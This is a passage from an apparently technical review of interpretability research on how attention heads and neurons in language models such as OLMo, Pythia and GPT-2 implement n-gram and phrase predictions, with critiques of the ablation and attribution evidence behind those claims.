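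The isolation in step 2 also needs care, and the published algorithm has no separate line for it. Suppose one isolates the earlier token's contribution before the final normalisation. This contribution is a vector y multiplied by the attention weight A. The normalisation divides a vector by its own size, so for any positive A,

N(A y) = N(y)

apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The attention weight cancels, and it was the only factor that depended on the current token. The "trigram" score would then be the same for every middle token, so one would have to bring the attention weight back in afterwards to get a real trigram table.

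### Four heads in the first layer

Chen and colleagues read the top trigrams and assigned roles to four heads, giving one example for each. To test a role, they ran the model on the first two tokens of the example and recorded the logit of the third. They then ran the model again without the head and took the difference between the two logits. In the example for head 2, the token "s" follows "Lemma let". Here "s" is a variable name, since a lemma in a mathematics text often begins with a phrase such as "let s be".

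| Head | Role | Input | Token measured | Change in its logit | Its odds after removal, as a share of its odds before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Mathematics and LaTeX | "Lemma let" | "s" | −0.1570 | 85.5% |
| 16 | "for … purposes" | "for use" | "purposes" | −0.0019 | 99.8% |
| 26 | Dates | "20" + "23" | "-" | −0.0093 | 99.1% |
| 30 | "into account" or "into consideration" | "into account" | "possible" | −0.0001 | 99.99% |

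(LaTeX is a typesetting language that mathematicians use.) The last column converts the change in a token's logit into the change in its odds relative to any token whose logit stayed the same. If each token started with a probability of 50% and no other logit changed, removing head 2 would lower "s" to 46.1%, and removing head 16 would lower "purposes" to 49.95%.

The example for head 30 measures the logit of "possible" after "into account", so the model has already been given the end of the phrase. The example therefore doesn't show whether the head helps to predict "account" after "into", which is what its role suggests.

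Removing a feed-forward layer had much larger effects. The smallest drop among the OLMo suffix layers was 0.58, nearly four times the drop for head 2 and 5,800 times the drop for head 30. We would expect a smaller effect from a head, since it is only one of many in its layer, but the last three figures are close to zero. The 16-bit formats in which people often run such models also can't represent a change of 0.0001 in a number around 10, because neighbouring values there are at least 0.0078 apart. Chen and colleagues don't state the precision they used, but they would have needed a finer format if the logits were of that size.

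### Why the drops might be so small

As with the suffix layers, Chen and colleagues treat the drop in every logit as support for their readings. Four drops out of four are weak evidence, because all four would fall one time in 16 if removing a head were as likely to raise a logit as to lower it. It would also help to know how removing one of the layer's other heads affects "purposes", but they don't report this.

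They also explain the uneven effects in the same two ways as before. Overdetermination explains well why a model might keep predicting the same token after losing a head, but it explains less well why the logit barely moves. A logit is a sum, so if head 16 had been adding 1 directly to the logit for "purposes", removing the head would take that 1 away even if ten other components were also adding 1. The drop could shrink to 0.0019 only if later components made up for the loss, or if the head acted through a later layer that other inputs already drive just as strongly.

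Direct logit attribution could help settle this. If head 16 directly adds about 0.002 to the logit for "purposes", there is no large direct contribution for other components to compensate for when the head is removed. If it adds 1, later components are compensating for its removal. Chen and colleagues report neither these direct contributions nor the effect of removing several heads together.

Their other explanation is that they left out some paths, including any that run from a head through a feed-forward layer. A head may well have most of its effect through such paths, for example by switching on a particular neuron. But removing a head cuts all of its paths, including those they didn't examine. If head 16 promoted "purposes" through later feed-forward layers, the measured drop would already include that effect. The omitted paths can therefore explain why the trigram tables gave a head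 the wrong role, or only a minor one, but not why the head has so little effect on the token it is supposed to promote.

The test inputs may also have been unsuitable. They had only two tokens, so the earlier token was also the first in the text, and attention heads in many models attend to the first position almost regardless of which token is there, a pattern called an attention sink. A head that recognises dates might also have a stronger effect in a document full of them than after "20" and "23" alone.

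A simpler explanation is that these heads matter little for these phrases. With so many triples, some at the top of a head's table will look like familiar phrases by chance, and the final normalisation hides how weak the head's output is. For heads 16, 26 and 30, this explanation fits the measurements at least as well as overdetermination does. The evidence for head 2 is stronger, since a 14.5% fall in the odds from one head among many could be a real contribution, but it comes from a single example without a control.

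### Reading relations from the output-value table

Researchers have tested weight readings of attention heads more thoroughly elsewhere. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (Elhelo and Geva, 2024) builds on a 2022 proposal by Dar and colleagues to read a transformer's parameters in embedding space. For an attention head, this means multiplying the output-value product by the embedding matrix on both sides, which gives a table of scores for every pair of tokens, and looking at the highest scores. Where a model uses different matrices for embedding and unembedding, Elhelo and Geva put the unembedding on the output side, so their table contains the same scores o(a, c) as before.

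They see two problems with taking the highest scores in the whole table. Tokens with long embedding vectors get high scores whatever the head does, and the top entries may all come from a few rows, so that they describe the head's effect on only a few tokens. They instead find the tokens that the head amplifies most, measured by the length of a token's vector after the output-value product divided by its length before, and then look at what those tokens promote. In GPT-2 XL, the average overlap between the two selections was 0.01, where 1 means identical sets. Chen and colleagues also started from high-scoring n-grams, so another selection rule might have given them quite different examples.

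Elhelo and Geva's method, MAPS, can also start from a known relation instead of a head. For the relation between countries and capitals, they collect pairs such as "France" and "Paris" and count how often the capital is among the top tokens in the country's row. They use the top 10 tokens for most relations and models, and the top 25 for Llama-3.1, which has a larger vocabulary. A head counts as implementing the relation if this happens for at least 15% of the pairs, a threshold they chose partly by comparison with randomly initialised heads. They tested 20 relations in six models.

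Most of these relations are not n-grams in the ordinary sense. "Paris" seldom comes directly after "France", and the past-tense relation maps "walk" to a whole word such as "walked", not to the suffix "-ed". But a head can use such a pair in a skip-trigram. In "The capital of France is", it can attend from "is" to "France" and promote "Paris". MAPS leaves out the query-key table, so it shows what a head would promote if it attended to "France", but not when it attends there.

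To check the readings, Elhelo and Geva ran the models on sentences such as "This is a document about England" and looked at which tokens each head promoted at the last word. They compared these results with the scores from the weights. In Llama-3.1 8B, the correlation across heads for the past-tense relation was 0.91 when they made each head attend only to the word itself, and 0.86 with ordinary attention. For the relation between a word and its last letter, the correlation fell from 0.67 to 0.36, so for some relations context changes a head's output a lot.

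They also removed heads, and this experiment had the controls that are missing from the OLMo study. They set the outputs of the heads that scored highest on a relation to zero, asked the model questions that require the relation, and compared the result with removing random heads. They also tested the model on control tasks. These are some of the accuracies for one of the models:

| Relation | All heads intact | Relation heads removed | Random heads removed | Control tasks, all heads intact | Control tasks, relation heads removed |
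|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Year to following year | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Adjective to comparative | 0.91 | 0.20 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.63 |
| Word to first letter | 0.91 | 0.34 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| Verb to past tense | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

The result for capitals is very clear. Removing the heads eliminated the ability completely, while removing random heads had almost no effect and the control tasks were unaffected. The heads for comparatives are less specific, because removing them also lowered accuracy on the control tasks from 0.92 to 0.63. The past-tense task is the closest to the suffix question, but its result is not very informative because the intact model got only 22% of these questions right.

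Removing many heads together also addresses overdetermination, because it removes backup heads that implement the same relation. Elhelo and Geva removed up to 150 heads in most models. Pythia 6.9B, for example, has 1,024. Their experiment therefore supports the method's choice of heads as a group, but it doesn't show that any particular head matters.

In their maps of all six models, the heads that implement relations are mostly in the middle and upper layers, whereas Chen and colleagues examined only the first layer. Phrase completion might be simpler than implementing relations and happen earlier, but the first layer may be an unlikely place to find heads with a strong direct effect on the output.

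### Heads that lower tokens

The readings so far start with the highest scores in a table, but a head can also lower scores. One example is copy suppression, which McDougall and colleagues described in GPT-2 small in 2023. When earlier layers predict a token that already occurs in the text, the suppressing head attends to that earlier occurrence and lowers the token's logit. In the head's output-value table, tokens would tend to have low scores in their own rows, the opposite of the pattern in a copying head's table.

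To find such heads, Elhelo and Geva reverse the sign of the table and apply the same test. For capitals, they check whether "Paris" is among the tokens that "France" lowers most. A list of a head's top trigrams would miss this effect. The query-key reading from embeddings could miss it too, because where a copy suppression head attends depends on what the model is about to predict. Earlier layers have to add that prediction to the residual stream, so the current token's embedding doesn't contain it.

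The token detectors in OPT also lower the score of a token the model has already seen, but they are neurons and act on the current token, whereas copy suppression can act on a token from much earlier in the text.

### N-grams copied from the prompt

A head can also complete a phrase that is not stored in the weights. Suppose a story introduces a character named "Orla Venn", and "Orla" appears again 500 words later. A model can predict "Venn" even if the name never occurred in its training data, because the first mention is still in the prompt. The usual mechanism is the induction head, which Elhage and colleagues found in small attention-only models with at least two layers.

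An induction head depends on a head in an earlier layer that copies information about each token into the next position. The position of "Venn" therefore also records that "Orla" came just before it. When the second "Orla" is the current token, the induction head attends to the position with this record and raises the logit of "Venn".

The output-value table of such a head would show only that tokens tend to promote themselves. It wouldn't list "Orla Venn" or any other phrase. About 10 of the 12 heads in Elhage and colleagues' one-layer model copy in this general way, according to an online review, *[Review] A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, even though that model can't form induction heads. A jet trigram table has no entry for an induction head's phrases either, because the paths it covers pass through only one attention layer.

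*Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues, 2026) works out what kind of n-gram model an induction head can compute. A head that attends only to exact matches reproduces the count ratio C(a b) / C(a), with counts from the prompt instead of a training corpus. This works badly for longer contexts because most sequences of several tokens occur at most once in a prompt. Builders of n-gram tables had the same problem and dealt with it by smoothing, which mixes the counts for long contexts with those for shorter ones.

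D'Angelo and colleagues proved that a two-layer attention circuit can do something similar. In the simplest version, the probability of the next token m is

P(m) = Σₛ exp(β nₛ) [xₛ = m] / Σₛ exp(β nₛ)

The sum runs over earlier positions s. Here nₛ is the number of tokens just before s that match the tokens at the end of the prompt, position by position. The bracket is 1 if the token at s is m and 0 otherwise, and β sets how much more weight the head gives to better matches.

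Suppose the prompt ends in "in large" and the circuit compares two tokens. Earlier in the prompt, "in large" was followed once by "part", and "a large" was followed once by "house". Ten other positions match neither token and are followed by other words. If exp(β) is 4, the weights are 16 for "part", 4 for "house" and 1 for each of the ten, which sum to 30. "Part" then gets a probability of 0.53 and "house" gets 0.13. If exp(β) is 100, "part" gets 0.99, so the circuit counts almost only exact matches. If exp(β) is 4 but "in large" had never occurred earlier, "house" would have the highest probability, at 4/14 or 0.29. The circuit therefore falls back on the shorter match without needing a separate rule.

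A head can also smooth its predictions by giving a fixed amount of attention to a marker at the beginning of the text, which has the same effect as adding a constant to every count. Suppose the vocabulary has five tokens and the constant is 1. If the current context has occurred twice and the same token followed it both times, that token gets a probability of (2 + 1) / (2 + 5), or 0.43, instead of 1.

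To see whether training finds this solution, D'Angelo and colleagues trained small two-layer transformers on artificial sequences with a five-token vocabulary, in which the next token depends on the previous two. They drew a new random table of probabilities for every sequence, so the model had to estimate the n-gram probabilities from the prompt instead of storing them in its weights. The trained models, including a standard one with a feed-forward block, learned the predicted circuit. First-layer heads copied the previous token and the one before it, and a second-layer head spread its attention over full and partial matches. On sequences where shorter contexts carried information about longer ones, a version of the circuit with two adjustable numbers predicted as well as the fully trained models.

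These models are very different from OLMo-7B, and the experiments don't show that induction heads in large pretrained models smooth their counts in this way. But they show that n-gram-like behaviour can arise without any phrase being stored, so a test of predictions read from a head's weights has to rule out copying. On ordinary text, a head that raises "account" after "into" may be copying from an earlier "into account". The two-token inputs that Chen and colleagues used rule this out because they contained none of the tokens being measured. A test on longer passages would have to measure the head at the phrase's first occurrence in each text.

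## Continuing German words in a small Pythia model

The text before a phrase can change how a model continues it, even if the phrase does not appear in that text. After "Institut" and "ion", an English speech about the European Union may well continue with the plural ending "s", and a German one with "en" ("Institutionen"). In *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023) report that one feed-forward neuron in a small model fires on German text, and that later layers complete certain German n-grams well only when this neuron is active. They call these contextual n-grams.

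The model is Pythia 70M, one of the smallest in a family of open models from the research group EleutherAI. It has six layers with about 12,000 feed-forward neurons in total. The German neuron is number 669 in layer 3 (L3N669). Layers are numbered from 0, so only layers 4 and 5 come after layer 3.

### Finding the German neuron

Quirke and colleagues took their search method, sparse probing, from *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023), a study that preceded the work on universal neurons. Sparse probing restricts a classifier to a few neurons or even one. With single-neuron probes, Gurnee and colleagues found neurons in Pythia models that fire almost only on French, on Go code, or on patent documents.

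For German, Quirke and colleagues used multilingual text from the European Parliament. They recorded each neuron's activation 10,000 times on German and 10,000 times on English, fitted a threshold on 16,000 of these values, and tested it on the other 4,000. The score was

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

where the precision P is the share of items labelled German that really are German, and the recall R is the share of German items that the probe labels correctly. L3N669 had the highest score of all the neurons, 0.97. A probe that labelled everything German would get 0.67, because half the items are German (P = 0.5 and R = 1).

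A high score shows only that the neuron separates German from English in parliamentary text. It could also fire on Dutch, for instance, and the model might not use it. To find out whether the model uses it, Quirke and colleagues fixed the neuron's activation at its average on English text and measured the loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the actual next token. In the fully trained model, the loss on German text rose by over 10%. A 10% rise in loss would lower a probability of 0.30 to 0.27.

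Gurnee and colleagues had found a similar effect for French. Setting one neuron to zero in the 70-million-parameter model raised the loss on French text by 8% on average and left other text nearly unaffected. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, ablating one neuron raised the loss by only 0.2%. A single neuron may therefore have this much influence on a whole language only in very small models.

Quirke and colleagues don't report the loss on English text when L3N669 is ablated. That loss should hardly change, because they replace the neuron's activation with its average on English. On German text, the same replacement removes the signal that the text is German without shutting the neuron down. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) treats the replacement value as a dose that sets the strength of an intervention. If Quirke and colleagues had averaged over a mixture of German and English, the replacement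 value would have fallen between the neuron's usual levels for the two languages, and the measured damage would probably have been smaller.

### Choosing the n-grams

Quirke and colleagues then looked for predictions that depend on the neuron:

1. They searched the text for tokens whose loss rises a lot, by way of later layers, when the neuron is ablated.
2. They kept those that the intact model predicts well and for which the effect through later layers is larger than the neuron's direct effect on the output.
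3. They took each token with the two before it as a trigram, placed it after 20 tokens drawn at random from the 100 most frequent German ones, and tested it again.

This left 189 trigrams. The third step is a good control because a random string of common German tokens has no grammar or topic and is unlikely to contain an earlier copy of the trigram that an induction head could use. The model can therefore use little more than the trigram's first two tokens and the language of the tokens around them.

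Ablating the neuron raised the loss on these trigrams by over 100%. If the loss on a token doubles, the token's probability is squared, so 0.30 would become 0.09. But Quirke and colleagues selected the trigrams for a large effect, and they point out that the result is not evidence about n-grams in general. Most German trigrams might depend on the neuron only slightly.

### Two routes to the output

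L3N669 can affect the prediction directly, through its value vector's contribution to the unembedding's input, and indirectly, by changing the input to layers 4 and 5, which may change their outputs.

Direct logit attribution covers only the first route. Quirke and colleagues applied it to 188 frequent tokens in each language, leaving out numbers, punctuation and tokens frequent in both languages. The neuron strongly raises the German tokens and has almost no effect on the English ones. This effect favours the same common German tokens after every word, so it can't explain why a particular ending follows a particular stem.

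The second route follows *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023), which separates an ablation's total effect into a direct and an indirect part. The final stream is r + n + m, where n is the neuron's output, m is the output of the layers after it, and r is everything else. The neuron's output at its English level is n′, and m′ is what the later layers write when they receive n′. Saving the later layers' outputs from one run and inserting them into another makes it possible to combine n′ with m, or n with m′.

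Quirke and colleagues don't print any of their 189 trigrams, so take "Institutionen" as an illustration, and suppose the tokeniser splits it into "Institut", "ion" and "en". As the model reads "ion" in a German speech, attention heads have already brought in information about the surrounding words, and L3N669 fires. Heads can also supply the previous token, "Institut". Layers 4 and 5 then have the stem and the language together, and they raise "en". With invented numbers, and with "s" as the only rival, the four possible runs might look like this:

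| Run | Final stream | Margin of "en" over "s" | Probability of "en" | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | r + n + m | 2.0 | 0.88 | 0.13 |
| Direct effect only | r + n′ + m | 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.20 |
| Indirect effect only | r + n + m′ | −1.0 | 0.27 | 1.31 |
| Full ablation | r + n′ + m′ | −1.5 | 0.18 | 1.70 |

If the scale of the final normalisation stays fixed, the direct route accounts for 0.5 of the margin and the indirect route for 3.0, which add up to the full drop of 3.5. The loss increases by 0.07 for the direct route, 1.19 for the indirect route and 1.57 for the full ablation. The first two don't add up to the third, so a split of the loss into percentages would be only approximate. Direct logit attribution would measure only the 0.5 from the direct route, while an ordinary ablation would measure the full 3.5 without showing that most of it runs through later layers.

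In Pythia 70M, both routes raised the loss on German text considerably. On the 189 trigrams, the increase came from the indirect route. Quirke and colleagues show these splits as curves and give no percentages. The trigram result also partly reflects the selection, because they kept only trigrams whose indirect effect was larger than their direct effect.

A row in a table of token predictions can therefore mix continuations that the model distinguishes by context. A context-free bigram table, like those for the layers of OLMo-7B and Llama-2-7B, has one row for "ion", whatever the language of the text. Even a trigram table would have a single row for "Institut" plus "ion", containing both "s" and "en". The neuron that determines which one the model predicts responds to words that may be far outside the trigram, so neither table would have an entry for it.

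### Which later neurons?

The experiments support a less specific claim than the one in the abstract, which is that neurons in late layers recognise and continue the n-grams. The indirect effect includes everything that passes through the attention heads and feed-forward layers in layers 4 and 5, and Quirke and colleagues don't measure the two separately. They also don't name any later neuron, and they say that the contextual n-grams are not aligned with individual neurons, which would mean that a combination of many neurons recognises each n-gram.

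In newer work, researchers can sometimes identify the individual neurons involved. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) describes a group of nine neurons in seven layers for the plural ending "-s". The researchers tested all 512 subsets of the group and measured how far each moved the prediction from the intact model's. They used 100 prompts for which the whole group had already proved necessary and sufficient, so the test measures how the effect is divided among the neurons on those prompts, but not how often the model relies on the group.

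It is also somewhat unclear how to interpret an indirect effect. McGrath and colleagues expected ablation to do at least as much damage as the direct effect suggests, because it can also disrupt later layers. In a model with 7 billion parameters, they found that it did less damage for most prompts and layers, because of self-repair. When they ablated attention layer 18, for example, attention layer 20 contributed more than before. With L3N669, the later layers add to the damage instead. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) uses the term "downstream breakage" for cases where later components perform worse after an ablation.

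The name suggests a less interesting explanation than a circuit for German n-grams, which is that layers 4 and 5 may just process German tokens poorly when the neuron is at its English level, because they rarely receive that combination. The neuron does often take this value, though, so the input is less unusual than it could be. This could be tested further by putting the same trigrams after 20 common English tokens and leaving the model intact. If the German endings also became much less likely there, the later layers would probably be using the language signal in normal operation. Quirke and colleagues don't describe such a test.

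### How the parts came together in training

EleutherAI published copies of Pythia saved at many points in training, so Quirke and colleagues could repeat their measurements on earlier versions of the model. These are the main stages, by the number of the saved copy:

| Checkpoint | State of the model |
|---|---|
| About 10 | Performance on English and German improves rapidly; the model learns almost all of the 189 trigrams; many neurons separate German from English |
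| 13 | L3N669 reaches an F1 score of 0.9 |
| 20 | Ablating L3N669 raises the loss on German text by 0.4% |
| 30 | L3N669 reaches 0.97; until about this point, ablating it hardly affects the trigrams |
| 100 | Ablating L3N669 raises the loss on German text by over 10% |

Both parts were therefore useful before they were connected. The trigram predictions lowered the loss on German text without help from the neuron, and the neuron directly made common German tokens more likely. The trigram predictions came to depend on the neuron only later. Quirke and colleagues call the result a second-order circuit because it is built from parts that already exist.

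The dependence grew slowly, over dozens of checkpoints. This is compatible with the theory that models acquire each ability in a short, sudden step and that smooth progress is the sum of many such steps, and Quirke and colleagues don't claim that it refutes the theory. An average over 189 trigrams would also rise smoothly if each trigram became dependent suddenly but at a different time. Curves for single trigrams would show whether each change was sudden or gradual.

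The selection of trigrams could also exaggerate the growth. Quirke and colleagues probably chose them with the fully trained model, so they picked the trigrams that ended up most dependent. Such a group would tend to show a rise even if the average German trigram did not. The figures for ordinary German text, which rose from 0.4% to over 10%, avoid this problem.

The early jump coincided with the warm-up, a phase at the start of training in which the size of the updates gradually increases, so the jump's suddenness may be due to the training schedule. The conference abstract for *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models* describes the context neuron as forming gradually, whereas the full paper places most of its formation in the early jump. The neuron's score kept improving until checkpoint 30, so both descriptions have some merit.

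Earlier research suggests that models fit increasingly long n-grams as training goes on, and *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) takes that research as a starting point. In Pythia 70M, the German trigrams appeared early and then came to depend more on a context much wider than three tokens. The 2025 project trained six copies each of three kinds of model from different random starts and released 1,314 checkpoints. These would suit a test of whether the same order recurs in other training runs.

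The second-order circuit's formation is puzzling because the model's loss on the trigrams barely improved while it formed. Quirke and colleagues suspect that the circuit reduces interference. A model has to recognise far more n-grams than it has neurons, so a single neuron can respond to several of them. For example, Gurnee and colleagues found that neuron 111 in layer 1 of Pythia 70M fires on "factors" in "prime factors" and on the phrase "International Coven". Across 10 billion tokens, 16 of the neuron's 20 strongest activations were on "he" in German words beginning with "Schönhe", as in "Schönheit" (beauty).

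A later layer that uses this neuron to predict the "it" of "Schönheit" would also get a false signal from "prime factors" in an English text. If the prediction also depends on L3N669 being active, the false signal does no harm. The benefit of this dependence would then appear mainly in texts that don't contain the trigram, which would explain why the trigram loss stayed flat. Quirke and colleagues offer this as speculation. One could test it by setting L3N669 to its German-text level on English text and checking whether the model predicts German endings.

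### German neurons that the model unlearned

L3N669 was one of 229 neurons, or about 2% of the total, that reached an F1 score of at least 0.85 at some point in training. Most reached their peak around checkpoint 10 and had lost much of their accuracy by checkpoint 15. When Quirke and colleagues ablated the neurons one at a time, most had no noticeable effect on the loss in either language.

They don't know why so many of these neurons formed. They point to a similar pattern in image classifiers, where neurons that respond to a single class of object appear early and later fade. One possible explanation is that the model first learns which tokens are common, and these differ greatly between German and English. A strong difference between the two languages in the residual stream could then show up in hundreds of neurons, whether or not later layers use them. The neurons may also have mattered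 as a group, which ablating them one at a time can't rule out.

### Context-sensitive neurons in GPT-2 small

A neuron needs attention heads to bring in a summary of the surrounding tokens if it is to reflect the language of a text. Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, worked out how some heads do this in the first layer of GPT-2 small. His method needs the model's weights and a single sample text.

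The obstacle is the softmax denominator, which keeps any token from having a fixed influence. Gibson writes the attention on position i approximately as

Aᵢ = pᵢ g(xᵢ) / Σⱼ pⱼ g(xⱼ)

where pᵢ is the head's preference for that position and g(xᵢ) depends on the token there. If a head spreads its attention widely and g varies little, no single token changes the denominator much. With 500 equally weighted positions and g = 1 everywhere, tripling g for one token raises the denominator only from 1 to 1.004. It can therefore be treated as a constant, and Gibson takes its value from the sample text.

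He did this for six heads and combined them. Their joint input to a neuron then becomes a simple sum,

input ≈ Σᵢ pᵢ c(xᵢ)

where c(t) is the amount that token t contributes wherever it occurs, adjusted for position. The weights and the fixed denominators give c(t) for the whole vocabulary, so each neuron gets a token list of a new kind. It contains the surrounding tokens that make the neuron fire instead of the next tokens that it promotes.

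For neuron 704, the tokens with the highest values include "favour", "centre", "colour", "BBC" and "£", and those with the lowest include "color", "center", "baseball" and "GOP". The neuron fires on Commonwealth rather than American English. It did not fire on the sample text, so the evidence for this role comes from the weights. The high end also contains stems such as "recogn" and "organis", while "recognize" appears whole at the low end, presumably because the tokeniser has single tokens for American spellings and splits some British ones. Other neurons respond to astronomy, religion or program code.

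Gibson compared the formula with the heads' actual input to the neurons on 1,000 web texts. The median correlation was 0.95, and the median share of variance left unexplained was 14%. Some of the error is systematic. For example, the formula consistently underestimates the input to the religion neuron on the Bible, which has an unusual proportion of very common words such as "the" and "of". He also fixed the current token as "the" throughout, at the middle of the model's context window.

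A neuron like 704 could help GPT-2 choose "ise" over "ize" after a stem, much as L3N669 helps to choose German endings. But Gibson studied what makes the GPT-2 neurons fire and did not ablate them or trace their effect on the output. His method also cannot yet explain how L3N669 detects German, because it starts from plain token embeddings, whereas layer 3 receives the outputs of three earlier layers. Pythia also encodes position by rotating the query and key vectors, so a head may attend more to one token than another at some distances and less at others.

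## Attention heads that switch on next-token neurons

Gibson started with the surrounding words and asked which neurons they activate. Other researchers have started with neurons whose main effect is to make one token more likely, and traced back to the attention heads that activate them. The best-known of these neurons makes the word "an" more likely.

### The neuron for "an"

For *We Found An Neuron in GPT-2*, Miller and Neo (2023) needed a prompt that would make GPT-2 predict "an". Such a prompt was surprisingly hard to find, and they switched from the smallest version of the model to GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters, 36 layers). Their final prompt mentions picking a pear from a pear tree and ends in "I climbed up the apple tree and picked". The model then gives "an" a probability of 64%. If "lemon" replaces "apple", it gives "a" a higher probability than "an".

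Since the two prompts differ in a single word, Miller and Neo could use activation patching, which puts information back instead of taking it out. They ran the model on the lemon prompt, replaced one component's output with its output on the apple prompt, and measured how much of the difference came back:

recovery = (d_patched − d_lemon) / (d_apple − d_lemon)

Here d is the logit of "an" minus the logit of "a". A recovery of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it restored the whole difference. Patching feed-forward layer 31 (counting from 0) gave a recovery of 0.49. Neurons in the same layer don't affect one another, so Miller and Neo could patch them one by one. Patching neuron 892 alone gave 0.50, so the other 5,119 neurons in the layer contributed nothing on balance.

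The neuron does this through its value vector, which has a higher dot product with the unembedding vector of "an" than with that of any other token. No other neuron in the model matches "an" as well. The other tokens this neuron raises most are variants such as "An".

Miller and Neo ran the model on about 10 million tokens of varied text to see what the neuron does beyond a single prompt, and grouped the positions by the neuron's activation. The stronger the activation, the more often "an" was the top prediction, and above an activation of about 10 it almost always was. The model may also predict "an" when this neuron is not strongly active, because other neurons match "an" fairly well too and may produce the prediction in some texts.

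"An" was the top prediction only about 1,500 times, though it occurred 12,000 times in the text. Miller and Neo read this as systematic under-prediction, but a count of top predictions can't establish that. A model that gave "a" a 60% probability and "an" 20% whenever the context didn't determine which came next might be perfectly calibrated, yet "an" would never be its top prediction in those cases.

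Some neurons found this way promote more than one token. The one that best matches "though" also raises "however", so its activation doesn't track either word cleanly. Miller and Neo got better results by requiring an exclusive match, in which the neuron and the token are each other's best match. In the five most exclusive pairs, the neuron's activation correlated strongly with the prediction of its token.

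### Choosing the article before the noun

"An" is correct only if the next word starts with a vowel sound, and the model has to choose the article before it writes that word. In the apple prompt, the noun is already in the text. Patching the attention layers suggests that layer 26, five layers below the neuron, brings information about "apple" to the position of "picked". Predicting "an" here needn't involve planning, since a skip-trigram from "apple" to "an" would be enough.

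In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) tested five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on prompts that leave the noun out, such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an accountant". The two smallest models always chose "a", and only the largest chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it.

They then used transcoders to trace which features activate which others. In the largest model, features for "accountant" activate features that make "an" more likely. Setting the noun's features to zero made "an" less likely in examples that a model had got right, and multiplying them by five made it more likely in examples that a model had got wrong. Where the right answer was "a", neither change had much effect.

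The noun's features had much of their effect on the output through other features. When Hanna and Ameisen held all other features fixed, so that the noun's features could only affect the output directly, the effects were much weaker. Information about "apple" may similarly activate neuron 892 in GPT-2 Large, but Hanna and Ameisen did not study that model.

Their result also doesn't show that models generally choose words far ahead. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) distinguishes information that a probe can read from information that patching shows the model uses. In Qwen3 models up to 32 billion parameters and Llama-3 models up to 70 billion, a probe could read information about later text from the line break, but the models relied on an earlier word instead.

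Miller and Neo looked briefly at what activates the "an" neuron. The residual stream begins to align with the neuron's key vector at around layer 16, and no single layer stands out as the cause. They did not examine individual attention heads.

### From a neuron back to its heads

Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, did this for many neurons at once. They score each neuron i by its best match with any token,

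sᵢ = maxₜ (vᵢ · eₜ)

where vᵢ is the value vector and eₜ is the token's embedding. The neurons with the highest scores are what they call next-token neurons. In GPT-2 Large they took the top 40 in each of the last five layers, 200 in all. They repeated the study on GPT-2 Small and Medium and on Pythia 160M and 1.4B, with the top 20 neurons from the last three or four layers.

For GPT-2, which uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, the score measures the neuron's effect on the logits. Pythia uses separate matrices, so measuring this effect would require the unembedding matrix.

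This definition is looser than an exclusive match. The neuron for "though" and "however" could qualify, and every layer has a top 40 whether or not any of its neurons is specific to a token. The score also depends on the scale of the value vector, which can be arbitrary. In a network with ReLU, one could double a neuron's key vector and halve its value vector without changing the model at all, but its score would halve. (GPT-2's GELU doesn't allow this exactly.)

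For each neuron, Neo and colleagues then looked for heads:

1. Run 10,000 prompts from the Pile, a mixed collection of web text, books, code and papers, and keep the 20 that activate the neuron most.
2. Shorten each prompt from the beginning for as long as the neuron keeps at least 80% of its activation.
3. Take the dot product of each head's output with the neuron's key vector.
4. Call a head active on that prompt if its result is more than two standard deviations above the average over heads.

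Step 3 is direct logit attribution with the neuron's key vector in place of an unembedding vector. It gives each head's share of the neuron's input, up to the scale of the normalisation. But the cut-off in step 4 is relative, so heads can count as active even if none of them has much influence on the neuron. If the scores followed a bell curve, about 2.3% of heads would count as active on every prompt, or about 15 of the 640 heads in GPT-2 Large up to layer 31.

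Neo and colleagues kept the heads that were active on 25% to 75% of a neuron's prompts, because these might distinguish between contexts. Many of the contexts look like n-grams. In GPT-2 Medium, one head activates the neuron for "day" in phrases like "it may one day", and another activates the same neuron in "modern-day" and "present-day". Other heads help complete "no choice but" in GPT-2 Medium and "little is known about" in Pythia 160M.

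If these readings are right, a model can store many phrases without a neuron for each, because the heads detect the beginning of a phrase and phrases with the same last token share a neuron. That would fit Shabalin and Piotrowski's failure to find dedicated neurons for most two-word phrases, though they studied newer models. This account doesn't extend to suffixes such as "-ing", because Neo and colleagues included only neurons whose tokens are whole words.

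### Descriptions written and scored by GPT-4

GPT-4 wrote the descriptions of these contexts. Neo and colleagues adapted to attention heads a method from OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), in which GPT-4 describes what a neuron responds to and then scores the description. They gave GPT-4 the prompts on which a head was active and those on which it wasn't, and asked for the difference. One head for the "as" neuron was active on "as early as" and "as high as" but not on "such as" or "so long as". GPT-4 described the active cases as approximate times, ranges and comparisons with a level.

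To test a description, the researchers took 10 new prompts that strongly activate the neuron. GPT-4 saw only the description and the prompt, and had to judge whether the head would be active. They describe the score as the average of the true positive rate and the true negative rate, but the formula they print is

½ (TP / (TP + FP) + TN / (TN + FN))

TP and FP are the numbers of right and wrong "active" answers, and TN and FN are the numbers of right and wrong "inactive" answers. The printed formula averages the fraction of "active" answers that are right and the fraction of "inactive" answers that are right. Suppose a head is active on 2 of the 10 prompts, and GPT-4 answers "active" for 6, including those 2. The two rates named in the text are then 1 and 0.5, which give a score of 0.75, while the printed formula gives 0.67.

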